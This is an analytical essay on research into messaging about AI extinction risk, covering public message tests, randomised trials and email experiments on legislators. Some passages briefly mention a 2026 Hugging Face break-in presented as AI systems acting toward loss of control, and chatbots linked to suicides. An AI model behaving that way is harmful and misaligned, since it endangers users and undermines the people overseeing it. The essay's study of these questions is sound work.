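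Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, can't explain why jobs ranked first and existential risk last, unless people believe that AI is already taking jobs. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, but a person who expects the first year's increase to repeat will predict that it is six times as large. If AI progress is exponential, someone who makes this mistake will think that dangerous systems are further off than they are, but should also underestimate how soon AI could take over most office work. An experimenter could test whether the bias explains the ranking by showing half the respondents how quickly AI has improved before they read the messages.

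The lack of personal reference points for extinction is the explanation that best fits the ranking. According to research on the self-reference effect, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and most people have a job, a child or a relative who has one. But some results fit this explanation less well. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the jobs messages, though many of them must be retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second. The researchers suggest that people of grandparents' age are especially concerned about AI's social consequences. That is plausible, but if a grandchild's prospects count as a personal reference point, so should a grandchild's survival, which extinction would threaten.

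The researchers also cite Google searches as evidence for this explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025 after news of Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Parents may well have found the story easy to relate to, but the amount of news coverage could also explain the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting political involvement.

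Their footnote on *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, shows how flexible the three explanations are. The film affected public opinion even though it dealt with mass death and a kind of war nobody had experienced. The researchers argue that viewers did have reference points, because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, a real precedent can overcome the wish to avoid thinking about death.

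The research firm Engagious ran dial tests in July and August 2026, in which members of focus groups turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead told the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened in July and was something like a precedent for an AI catastrophe. Most participants hadn't heard about it. Many were horrified, and the later part of the script, about future catastrophe, no longer struck them as scaremongering.

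Death avoidance would predict more denial as the danger became more believable. The August result fits a lack of reference points better, though most people had no personal experience of the break-in at a site for software developers. The break-in may have worked through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when an example comes easily to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this heuristic as a reason to talk about present-day harms, and after July 2026 it could also be a reason to talk about losing control of AI.

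Engagious made other changes between the two rounds, such as dropping the argument that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the risk sounds like Hollywood. Participants then brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the firm thinks these films may have given them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make a takeover seem like fantasy. The groups were small and there was no comparison script in August, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the break-in.

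Another, simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the claim. Many of those who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey gave that as their reason. People who think a claim is false won't find it compelling, whether or not they fear death. A campaigner trying to overcome disbelief would offer evidence, whereas one who blamed death avoidance would change the subject.

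Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the psychological theories "inferential" and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theories hold for messages about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* repeats the argument without that caution, presenting the three explanations as barriers that the researchers have identified.

### From everyday harms to a moratorium

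Trippenbach and colleagues also want to reduce catastrophic risk, and they think campaigns about everyday harms can help. A legislature that responds to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could later use the same powers and staff to deal with more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a broad environmental agenda. They present the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a forecast, and accept that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots.

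None of the measures they list is a moratorium. A company can pass an audit and go on to train a more capable model. The researchers didn't ask anyone about a pause or a ban, so their ranking doesn't show which message would raise support for one. The theme that came last might even be the most useful for that purpose, since Elsey and Moss found that belief in extinction from AI was associated with support for a pause but not reliably with support for ordinary regulation.

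A campaign can also use several themes together. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to Hugging Face, then to catastrophe, and ended with specific regulations. A MaxDiff test ranks such themes against one another, so it doesn't measure how well one message prepares listeners for the next.

The researchers had a professional interest in the result. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the paper as a joint project of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State, according to the paper's page at the Centre. Seismic uses media and data to "encourage action among key decision-makers and their constituents". In July 2025, three months before the message test, it announced that the public was ready to mobilise over AI's effects on relationships, children and work. The test supported a strategy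 that Seismic had already made public. The researchers also wrote the messages, and people who expect a theme to fail can unintentionally write it badly. But the researchers take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unimportant.

The respondents were members of the public judging single sentences on a screen. A legislator in a briefing can ask questions, check the answers with staff and consider the downsides of a position, and so may respond to a different message. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against opening with extinction in public, but it credits ControlAI with using catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred UK parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

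## Trials of extinction messages on the public

The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues had no baseline group, so a campaign can't use it to learn whether any message changes what people think or do. The campaign could find that out by running a randomised trial with a control group.

### What a control group adds

The control group sees no message or an unrelated one. Since chance decides who joins it, its members should on average resemble everyone else in age, politics and how much they already worried about AI. The effect of a message is then a subtraction:

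effect = average answer in the message group − average answer in the control group

If 45% of people who read an article about extinction support a moratorium, against 38% of the control group, the article's effect is seven percentage points. A second article would rank behind it whether support among its readers was 44% or 38%, but a campaigner could use the second article only in the first case, because 38% is no higher than support in the control group.

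The difference between groups is less reliable when the groups are small. With 300 people in each group, chance alone could move the difference in this example by nearly eight points either way, so a seven-point difference might be due to chance. With 1,500 in each, the margin falls to about three and a half points.

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, reports tests with and without a control group. In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about what AI is, read one of five definitions of AI, and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved, and the researchers concluded that seeing a definition was enough. But everyone saw a definition, so people might also have done better the second time because they had already thought about the questions.

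The institute's later experiments, with 7,867 US adults in three waves, did include a control group. Its members went straight to the questions, while everyone else first had a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds. This is a much better design, but a difference between the groups could come either from what the message said or from spending half a minute thinking about AI. Separating the two would require a control group that read something neutral about AI.

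FrameWorks counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. That threshold is standard, but it produces some false positives when researchers test many messages. If a team compared ten messages with a control group on ten outcomes, and none of the messages worked, about five of the hundred comparisons would appear significant.

All the messages in these experiments concerned bias, such as the idea that AI amplifies prejudices in the data it learns from, so the experiments provide no evidence about extinction messages. The pilot could still matter to campaigners because its two most effective definitions, one of which stated that AI has no awareness or consciousness, made people less likely to describe AI as sentient. The argument for extinction risk doesn't require AI to be conscious, but a few people who rejected the extinction statement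 in Rethink Priorities' survey gave AI's lack of consciousness or independence as their reason. A group that uses such a definition to explain bias could unintentionally strengthen that objection.

### Support for a pause before and after a news item

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory measured support for a moratorium. It recruited 300 US residents on Prolific, in groups of 50, and gave each group a news item about the dangers of AI. Before and after seeing it, participants said whether AI laboratories should pause for six months, on the terms of the March 2023 open letter, and whether the US government should step in if they did not. Participants could answer yes, no or maybe.

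| Question | | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should laboratories pause? | Before | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| | After | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Should the government impose a moratorium? | Before | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| | After | 35% | 34% | 31% |

On average, opponents outnumbered supporters before the news item but were outnumbered afterwards. Among those who wanted the laboratories to pause, the share who also wanted the government to enforce a pause rose from 70% to 80%. Initial support was far below the 51% that Elsey and Moss found in the same month, also on Prolific. Much of that gap is probably because participants could answer "maybe", which more than a third did.

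Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points after a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and by the same amount after a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted AI development shut down. It rose by 1.2 after a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, but by only 0.3 after a Fox News video and 0.1 after a Fox News article. The ratings measured how likely people were to vote, not whether they supported a pause, so someone who had just decided that a pause was foolish might also have given a higher rating.

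Final support for a pause by the laboratories was highest in the CNN and CNBC groups, at 54% each. Support for a government moratorium was 52% in the CNBC group and 44% in the CNN group. Each group had 50 people, so the margin of error is about 14 points and the ranking of the items is uncertain.

Russell and Marcus may have done well because both argued for a pause, the policy that the Observatory then asked about. The Fox article reported an AI pioneer's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and the Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. In one Fox group, the share who said yes to a pause fell. Hearing a credible person recommend a moratorium may therefore raise support for one more than hearing that AI might kill everyone. The outlet could also explain the difference, since Prolific's users may discount anything from Fox. A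 reader who commented on the results pointed out that these users are liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. A 15-point rise among 300 people is indeed hard to attribute to chance, but the Observatory describes no control group. Participants answered the same questions twice, with an alarming news item in between, and could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. If a control group had also gone from 24% to 30% just from being asked again, the news items would account for only nine points of the rise.

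Scores in the Fox groups barely rose, which is some evidence that repetition alone did not make people keener to vote. People may still have given the expected answer, because a clip in which a professor urges a pause makes that answer more obvious than a clip about the White House does. The Observatory also does not say that it assigned people to items at random. It listed seven items, although 300 people in groups of 50 would fill only six groups.

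### Whether extinction messages crowd out other concerns

Some critics of the campaigns accept that talk of extinction can alarm people and object to it for that reason. They argue that people can worry about only so much, and that every headline about the end of humanity leaves them less concerned about biased software, lost jobs and disinformation. In the critics' view, this would benefit AI companies, because regulators would focus on a hypothetical future instead of the companies' current products.

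In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They randomly assigned about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

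This result is good evidence that messages about extinction don't crowd out concern about AI's present harms. The sample was large, participants were randomly assigned what to read, and the result agrees with Clearer Thinking's finding that people who worry more about one danger from AI generally worry more about the others. Campaigners against present harms also have one less reason to see ControlAI or PauseAI as rivals for public sympathy.

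But people answering a questionnaire don't have to choose between risks. A participant can say that she is very concerned about both extinction and deepfakes. A committee with one free afternoon can hold a hearing on only one of them, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Crowding out could therefore still happen on the agendas of legislatures, newsrooms and funders, even if it doesn't happen in what individuals worry about. To detect it, researchers would have to track hearings, articles or grants over time.

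### Willingness to act in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, designed a trial around the difference between being concerned about extinction and acting on that concern. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects, the lab describes a "mobilization gap" in which majorities support stronger regulation in polls, but few people join a campaign or press a politician. The lab planned to measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a group.

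The trial ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults and tested 11 arguments, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The lab pre-registered the trial, recording its analysis plan in advance, which left it less freedom to pick the best-looking outcome afterwards. The lab reports in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that environmental arguments best predicted willingness to act, jobs ranked much lower and extinction came last.

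The article ranks the arguments in this order but doesn't give scores. The scores of 100, 58 and 14 come from an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigns to lead with everyday harms, and he doesn't explain how the lab calculated them. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others to it. The bottom score isn't zero, so zero may stand for people who read no argument. If it does, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one.

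Even on that reading, the scores don't show how large either effect was. If participants rated their willingness to act on a seven-point scale, for example, scores of 100 and 14 could mean that the environmental argument raised the average by 0.7 points and the extinction argument by 0.1, or that the increases were only 0.07 and 0.01. A campaign that led with extinction would lose a real advantage in the first case but almost nothing in the second.

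Participants in the trial could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of them (about 870 people or more) did. This shows that many people will sign a petition when a researcher presents one, but the figure is a total across all the arguments. Attributing signatures to any one argument would require comparing the share who signed after reading it with the share who signed in a control group.

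The lab could also reliably detect only fairly large differences between the arguments. If it divided participants evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. When about a quarter of people sign, chance can move the gap between two groups of that size by almost seven points either way. If 29% had signed after reading about the environment and 24% after reading about extinction, the lab could not have been confident that the arguments caused the gap. The petition also asked for regulation, which many people support without wanting a moratorium.

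The lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of arguments, because the lab could randomly assign which argument people read but not how angry they felt. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may be both angrier and readier to act. If anger does cause action, it might help explain why extinction came last. People can be angry with a data centre's owner, who applied for planning permission, or with the council that could refuse it, but an argument about a future superintelligence often names nobody. Coxon's warning might provoke more anger than an abstract one because it accuses the companies themselves.

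The lab has an indirect interest in the result. Climate Emergency Fund, which supports climate activists, was one of the lab's funders in the year before the proposal and has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A trial in which environmental arguments win supports that decision. Pre-registration limits how far this interest could affect the analysis, but it doesn't show that the lab wrote all 11 arguments equally well.

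### Why jobs led in America and not in Britain

Jobs came first in the American ranking but well behind the environment in the British trial. The simplest explanation is that Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message in the American study. The results are much closer for the subjects that both teams tested. In Britain, too, jobs scored far above extinction, and above harms to relationships, which scored 38.

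There is evidence that environmental arguments also work in the United States, which counts against a national difference as another explanation. The lab's ZNetwork article cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, most often for environmental reasons. In 2025, Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the United States with 2,142 people and a control group. Negative messages about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidising it. If Trippenbach and colleagues had included such a message, it might well have beaten the message about jobs in America too.

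The two teams also gave people different tasks. The American participants compared short messages, whereas the British participants spent time reading about a harm and then reported how willing they were to act. A longer text probably helps the environmental argument more than the one about job loss, because most readers need an explanation of how a chatbot affects a town's water supply. Researchers could test this by giving the same messages to people in both countries and using both methods.

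People can worry about job losses without becoming much more willing to act. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, researchers at King's College London found that seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects and 57% expect widespread unemployment. Social Change Lab says that job losses are the harm people mention most without prompting, yet reading about them raised willingness to act much less than reading about the environment. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that picked its message from a poll about worries would probably pick jobs, and might win sympathy without getting people to act.

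### Attitudes, intentions and signatures

The trials measured different things, so extinction messages could succeed in one and fail in another without any contradiction.

| Trial | Subject of the messages | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Dangers of advanced AI, in some cases with a call for a pause | Support for a six-month pause; likelihood of voting in a referendum |
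| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Concern about catastrophe and about present harms |
| Social Change Lab | 11 harms, including extinction | Willingness to act; signatures on a petition for AI regulation |
| FrameWorks Institute | Bias | Understanding of AI; support for policies to prevent harm |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental effects | Support for regulation and subsidies |

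Only the Observatory asked about a moratorium, and it had the weakest design. The better trials show that messages about catastrophe raise concern about catastrophe but are less effective than messages about other harms at motivating people to act. They did not test whether such messages raise support for a moratorium, which is what a campaigner for one most needs to know. A group that wants thousands of people outside a parliament should probably take Social Change Lab's result seriously. A group that wants to tell a legislator that her constituents would accept a ban needs people to change their opinion, which they can do without going to a protest.

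A message that changes people's attitudes may not change their behaviour. In two experiments from another field, with 14,779 people, researchers had AI chatbots try to change participants' attitudes and persuade them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes were correlated with the effects on behaviour. Conversations are more persuasive than articles, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how well leaflets or advertisements would work. The finding about correlation is more relevant to campaigners, since most message tests measure only attitudes, which are cheaper to measure than behaviour.

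The type of outcome may also explain why two studies disagree about stories. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that stating a risk directly worked better than vivid storytelling for messages about jobs and children. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* concluded from an experiment that vivid stories may be an effective way to convey the risks, particularly if they put a human face on them. The experimenters had GPT-4 draft short stories about AI in June 2023, then edited them to vary only the feature under test, keeping length and tone the same. They studied how people perceive a risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. The experimenters also used whole stories rather than single sentences. They added that vividness can go too far, as they thought the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

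Brodeur and colleagues found that it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered their environmental messages. Campaigners usually assume that the messenger does matter, which is why they quote Nobel laureates and former employees. The finding may not apply to Coxon, who was speaking against his own employer's interests.

Political conflict may matter more. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, in which one outcome was signing petitions on Change.org. They ran it in late 2024, when parties in these countries said little about AI, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. They studied AI and automation as an economic issue, and a threat to everybody's life may not divide people in the same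 way. If it does, a campaign still needs politicians to introduce a bill, but well-known sponsors from one party would give supporters of the other a reason to stay away.

### Results from before the accidents of 2026

All of these trials took place before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, some of them long before they were published. FrameWorks published its account in May 2026, but says it ran its survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023 and finished its last interviews in August 2024. Many of its participants had never used a chatbot when they answered.

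News can change a trial's results while the trial is running. Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, peaked. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the September bills could have had a similar effect on responses about loss of control. Engagious's August focus groups suggest such an effect, but they had no control group.

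A new trial might nevertheless find a smaller effect than the old ones did. Trials measure a message's effect by comparing people who read it with a control group who did not, but the control group also follows the news. In April 2023, a participant may have been hearing for the first time that serious scientists feared extinction. By the autumn of 2026, many people in a control group would have heard this already, so repeating it could add little, even if the public had become far more worried. In that case, the effect would be small because news coverage had already spread the campaign's message.

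The ranking of the arguments is perhaps more likely to still hold than the size of the effects, since extinction came last in both countries. Since the accidents, an extinction message can also begin with something AI systems have done, which was not possible in earlier trials. To test this kind of message, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the break-in, the break-in followed by a warning of extinction, the warning alone or an unrelated article, and then ask all of them about a moratorium.

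## Experiments on legislators' offices

Few researchers have run randomised trials on politicians. The trial closest to this subject took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, when Schiff and Schiff and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

### Stories and fact sheets about AI

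The researchers randomly sent each office one of six emails. Two contained a narrative, two contained expert information, and two, for the control group, gave only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed technological competition and the other stressed ethics. The competition narrative was about growing rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The expert emails gave neutral facts and linked to fact sheets. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

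Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff give the figure for narratives as 30% in their summary for a London School of Economics blog. They conclude that narratives work at least as well as expert information, even on a subject as technical as AI.

Both figures are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5% of the control group engaged, then with about 2,430 offices in each group, 122 control offices would have engaged, compared with 156 that were sent expert information and 163 that were sent narratives. In this example, chance alone could move the seven-office gap between the two kinds of email by about 34 offices in either direction. A trial of this size can therefore show that both kinds of email beat the control, but it could easily miss a moderate advantage for one over the other.

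The control emails also offered less to click on. Staff who were curious about AI could follow a link to an organisation's website, but not to a story or a fact sheet, so some of the increase may come from giving them something to read.

The competition and ethics emails did equally well with legislators of either party. This is mixed news for campaigners, because rivalry with China, a standard argument against a moratorium, attracted as much attention in this trial as wrongful arrest did.

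None of the messages Schiff and Schiff describe argued for a moratorium or warned of extinction. The emails asked legislators to read something and perhaps attend a webinar, whereas a campaigner for a ban asks them to oppose an industry.

Engagement was higher among offices in legislatures with more capacity and among those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Capacity varies widely, from state legislatures that meet for only a month a year to those with many full-time staff. Larger staffs have more people to open emails, so their higher engagement may not reflect greater interest. The difference between states with and without AI laws could have other causes, since the laws were not randomly assigned, but a plausible explanation is that newcomers to a subject are more willing to accept help with it. If so, a similar email would probably get less engagement in 2026, when there are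 enough state AI laws for Congress to fight over whether to override them.

### Who tells the story

The story of Robert Williams came from a think tank rather than from Williams himself. Researchers at Penn State have since used emails about substance use to test whether that matters. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers. The researchers had identified these policymakers as "legislative champions" because of their public statements or work on substance use bills.

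In the first two trials, recipients clicked on the attached fact sheet significantly more often when senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it than when the email had no story. In later trials the sender told somebody else's story, and recipients opened the email, replied to it and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, thinks policymakers may find such stories inauthentic.

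This seems to contradict Schiff and Schiff's finding that borrowed stories raised engagement by about a third, partly because the two studies used different control groups. The Penn State control email contained the same research as the other emails, without a story, so the fairer comparison is between Schiff and Schiff's narratives and their expert information, which did about equally well. Compared with plain information, then, a borrowed story did no better in Schiff and Schiff's study and worse in the Penn State study. The remaining difference may come from the audience, since legislators who already champion a cause don't need a story as much to get them interested.

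Jacob Coxon, the engineer who resigned from Anthropic, could write to a legislator about his own experience. A campaign group that retells his resignation is in the same position as the less successful senders in Penn State's trials. Those trials were about addiction, though, and a story about someone's addiction may seem more private than one about their job.

### Letters that appear to come from constituents

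Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell a constituent's letter from one written by a machine. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, they report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, education and health. The researchers then trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 12 of these letters and had it write 100 versions of each position.

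Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one fewer reply per 50 emails. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. The GPT-3 emails had lower reply rates on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by at most about four percentage points.

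The researchers told legislators about the deception afterwards, and several wrote back to explain how they had spotted suspicious letters. Some ignored anyone who did not identify themselves as a local constituent, and others knew their districts well enough to notice an unfamiliar name. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* quotes one from a less affluent district who said his constituents "write like they talk". GPT-3 also made mistakes, such as introducing a Rebecca Johnson as a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap in replies might well be smaller today.

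But legislators now know that anyone can produce such letters, and may trust all of them less. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) addresses this kind of indirect effect. Such an effect would matter to campaigns that rely on mass emails from supporters, because a genuine email helps them only if the office believes a constituent cared enough to write it.

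Kreps and Kriner measured replies because a busy legislator who answers a letter has made some judgement about the sender or the issue. A reply does not imply agreement, and a legislator may answer letters from both sides of the gun debate.

### Attention without action

In a separate trial, reported in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) sent state legislators two emails about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. The first reached 6,509 legislators. Of these, 1,220 opened it, 208 clicked on a link to a one-page policy brief, and only 16, or about one in 400, asked to consult the researcher.

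Apparent constituents received a reply to about one email in six, while only one office in 31 clicked on the researcher's brief, even though a click takes less effort than a reply. The trials covered different subjects and some replies may have been form letters, but the gap is large. Legislators have an obvious reason to answer people who can vote for them.

Purtle and colleagues sent three groups of legislators emails with different figures on child maltreatment. The first group received figures for their own state and what maltreatment cost public services there, the second received the state figures without the costs, and a control group received national figures without costs. The first group opened the first email more often than the control group (22.8% against 18.5%), but the whole increase came from Democrats. Democrats' open rate was 28.4% in the first group and 19.3% in the control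 group, while Republicans' rate hardly differed (17.4% against 17.8%).

The economic evidence had no detectable effect on clicks or requests for consultation. In social media posts and newsletters over the next two months, legislators who received it along with the state figures were more likely to mention child abuse or neglect than those who received the state figures alone, but less likely to mention "adverse childhood experiences", a broader term that the emails also used. The researchers attribute the higher open rate to the words "economic impact" in the subject line, which is all that recipients see before deciding whether to open an email. A campaigner who chose a subject line by its open rate could therefore pick one that made no difference to how many people read the brief or asked for help.

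The party difference is also less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same state could not pass different emails to one another. But offices in the same state tended to behave alike, so the trial was much less informative than one with 6,509 unrelated recipients. After allowing for this, the researchers still estimated that the economic version raised the odds of opening the first email by 21% over the control version, but the margin of error ranged from cutting the odds by almost half to more than doubling them.

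Even so, the Republican result suggests that legislators may be no better than voters at predicting which message will work on them. In an earlier survey, state legislators, especially Republicans, had described economic evidence and local data as extremely important. But Republicans in the trial opened the version with both no more often than the national one, and they opened the version with local data alone less often, at 11.3%.

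Purtle and colleagues could not tell whether a legislator or a staff member had opened an email, and any trial that counts clicks has the same problem. A staff member's click can still be valuable, because staff help decide what a legislator reads, but it shows even less about how the legislator will vote than the legislator's own click would.

Other researchers have measured outcomes closer to action. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a trial in which researchers sent legislative offices up to 75 research summaries over 13 months and studied how legislators used research in public discourse. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) uses field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group deliberation affect legislators' policy positions. Neither study was about AI, but both show that a campaign can measure more than clicks.

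### How AI becomes a party issue

A legislator who agrees with a message may still vote against a bill because it is associated with the other party. After their email trial, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators about AI with the political scientist Robin Jacobson. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislators in 44 states, collected in late 2021 and early 2022.

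Of the 7,355 state legislators invited, only about 2% took part. Participants were slightly more Republican than state legislators as a whole and may have been more interested in AI. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of less than about 17 points between the parties could be due to chance.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
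| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

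The parties agreed that AI was risky but disagreed about what to do. Nearly two-thirds of legislators preferred regulating AI immediately to waiting, with no significant difference between the parties. However, Republicans were much less supportive of formal rules and about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues used the survey and four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 to identify four things that can turn AI into a partisan issue: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who lobbies for it, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

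In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement that it be free of bias. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. The American Bail Coalition, the bail industry's trade group, was central to drafting the bill. The software threatened the industry's business because courts might use it to release more people without bail.

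Legislators' support for AI regulation can depend on the policy tool, as in Illinois. In 2019, both parties there supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires.

Colorado passed AI laws in 2021 and 2022, the first on party lines and the second with some Republican votes. The 2021 law covered AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for radical changes, and twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it. The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported the pause, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company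 with little experience of lobbying. An association of police chiefs also wanted to stop buying the systems until the state had rules for them.

The Colorado pause limited purchases by public bodies but not development by companies, so it only loosely resembles an AI moratorium. Still, it was a firm restriction on AI, and it won votes from both parties when academics were united, developers were poorly organised and the main users did not resist.

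A warning about extinction might avoid the first of the four triggers. Jacobson and colleagues found that bipartisan action was more likely when AI seemed to create a new problem than when it seemed to worsen one the parties already fought over, and neither party has a long-standing position on superintelligence. The policy tool is a greater obstacle, because a permanent ban enforced by a new federal department is among the most formal kinds of regulation and would enlarge the government's role in AI, which many Republicans in the survey disliked.

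The lobbying has also changed since 2022. AI investors and executives now have a super PAC, and Jacobson and colleagues think that better-coordinated lobbying has helped reduce the chance of bipartisan laws. Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group worth listening to on AI. That could make Republicans receptive to a warning from an AI executive, although conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups were unmoved by one. Both parties ranked academics second on average as a source of advice on AI's ethical and social effects, so a computer scientist with no ties to a company may be a safer messenger.

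### The missing trial

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned legislators to receive warnings about AI catastrophe, though a campaign group may have run one privately. Researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's design with six new emails. Each email would warn of extinction, warn of everyday harms or give no reason for concern, and would ask the legislator to support either a moratorium or compulsory safety tests.

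Because every reason would appear with both requests, the researchers could find out whether a warning of extinction helps a moratorium in particular:

extra help for a moratorium = (extinction − no reason, when the request is a moratorium) − (extinction − no reason, when the request is safety tests)

Each term is the share of offices that respond. A positive result would mean that the warning helps a request for a moratorium more than a request for safety tests, as Elsey and Moss's survey of the public suggests it might.

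An email experiment could measure clicks, but probably not anything closer to a vote. With 7,300 offices, about 1,220 would receive each email. If offices asked for meetings as rarely as legislators asked Purtle for a consultation, each email would produce about three requests, too few to compare the emails.

Face-to-face briefings might produce more action. A group that briefs legislators directly, such as ControlAI, cannot meet them all in the same month, so it could choose at random whom to invite first and use those still waiting as a control group. Suppose it invited 300 legislators and left 300 for later. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second signed its statement before the second group was invited, the ten-point gap would be well above the roughly six points that chance could explain.

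The group would have to compare everyone it had invited, including those who declined, with everyone still waiting. Counting only those who attended would exaggerate the effect, because legislators who accept a briefing on extinction are probably more worried about AI to begin with. Invited legislators might also talk to colleagues who were still waiting, which could make the briefings look less effective than they were. Assigning whole states or party groups would reduce this problem, but chance would affect the results much more, as in the child maltreatment trial.

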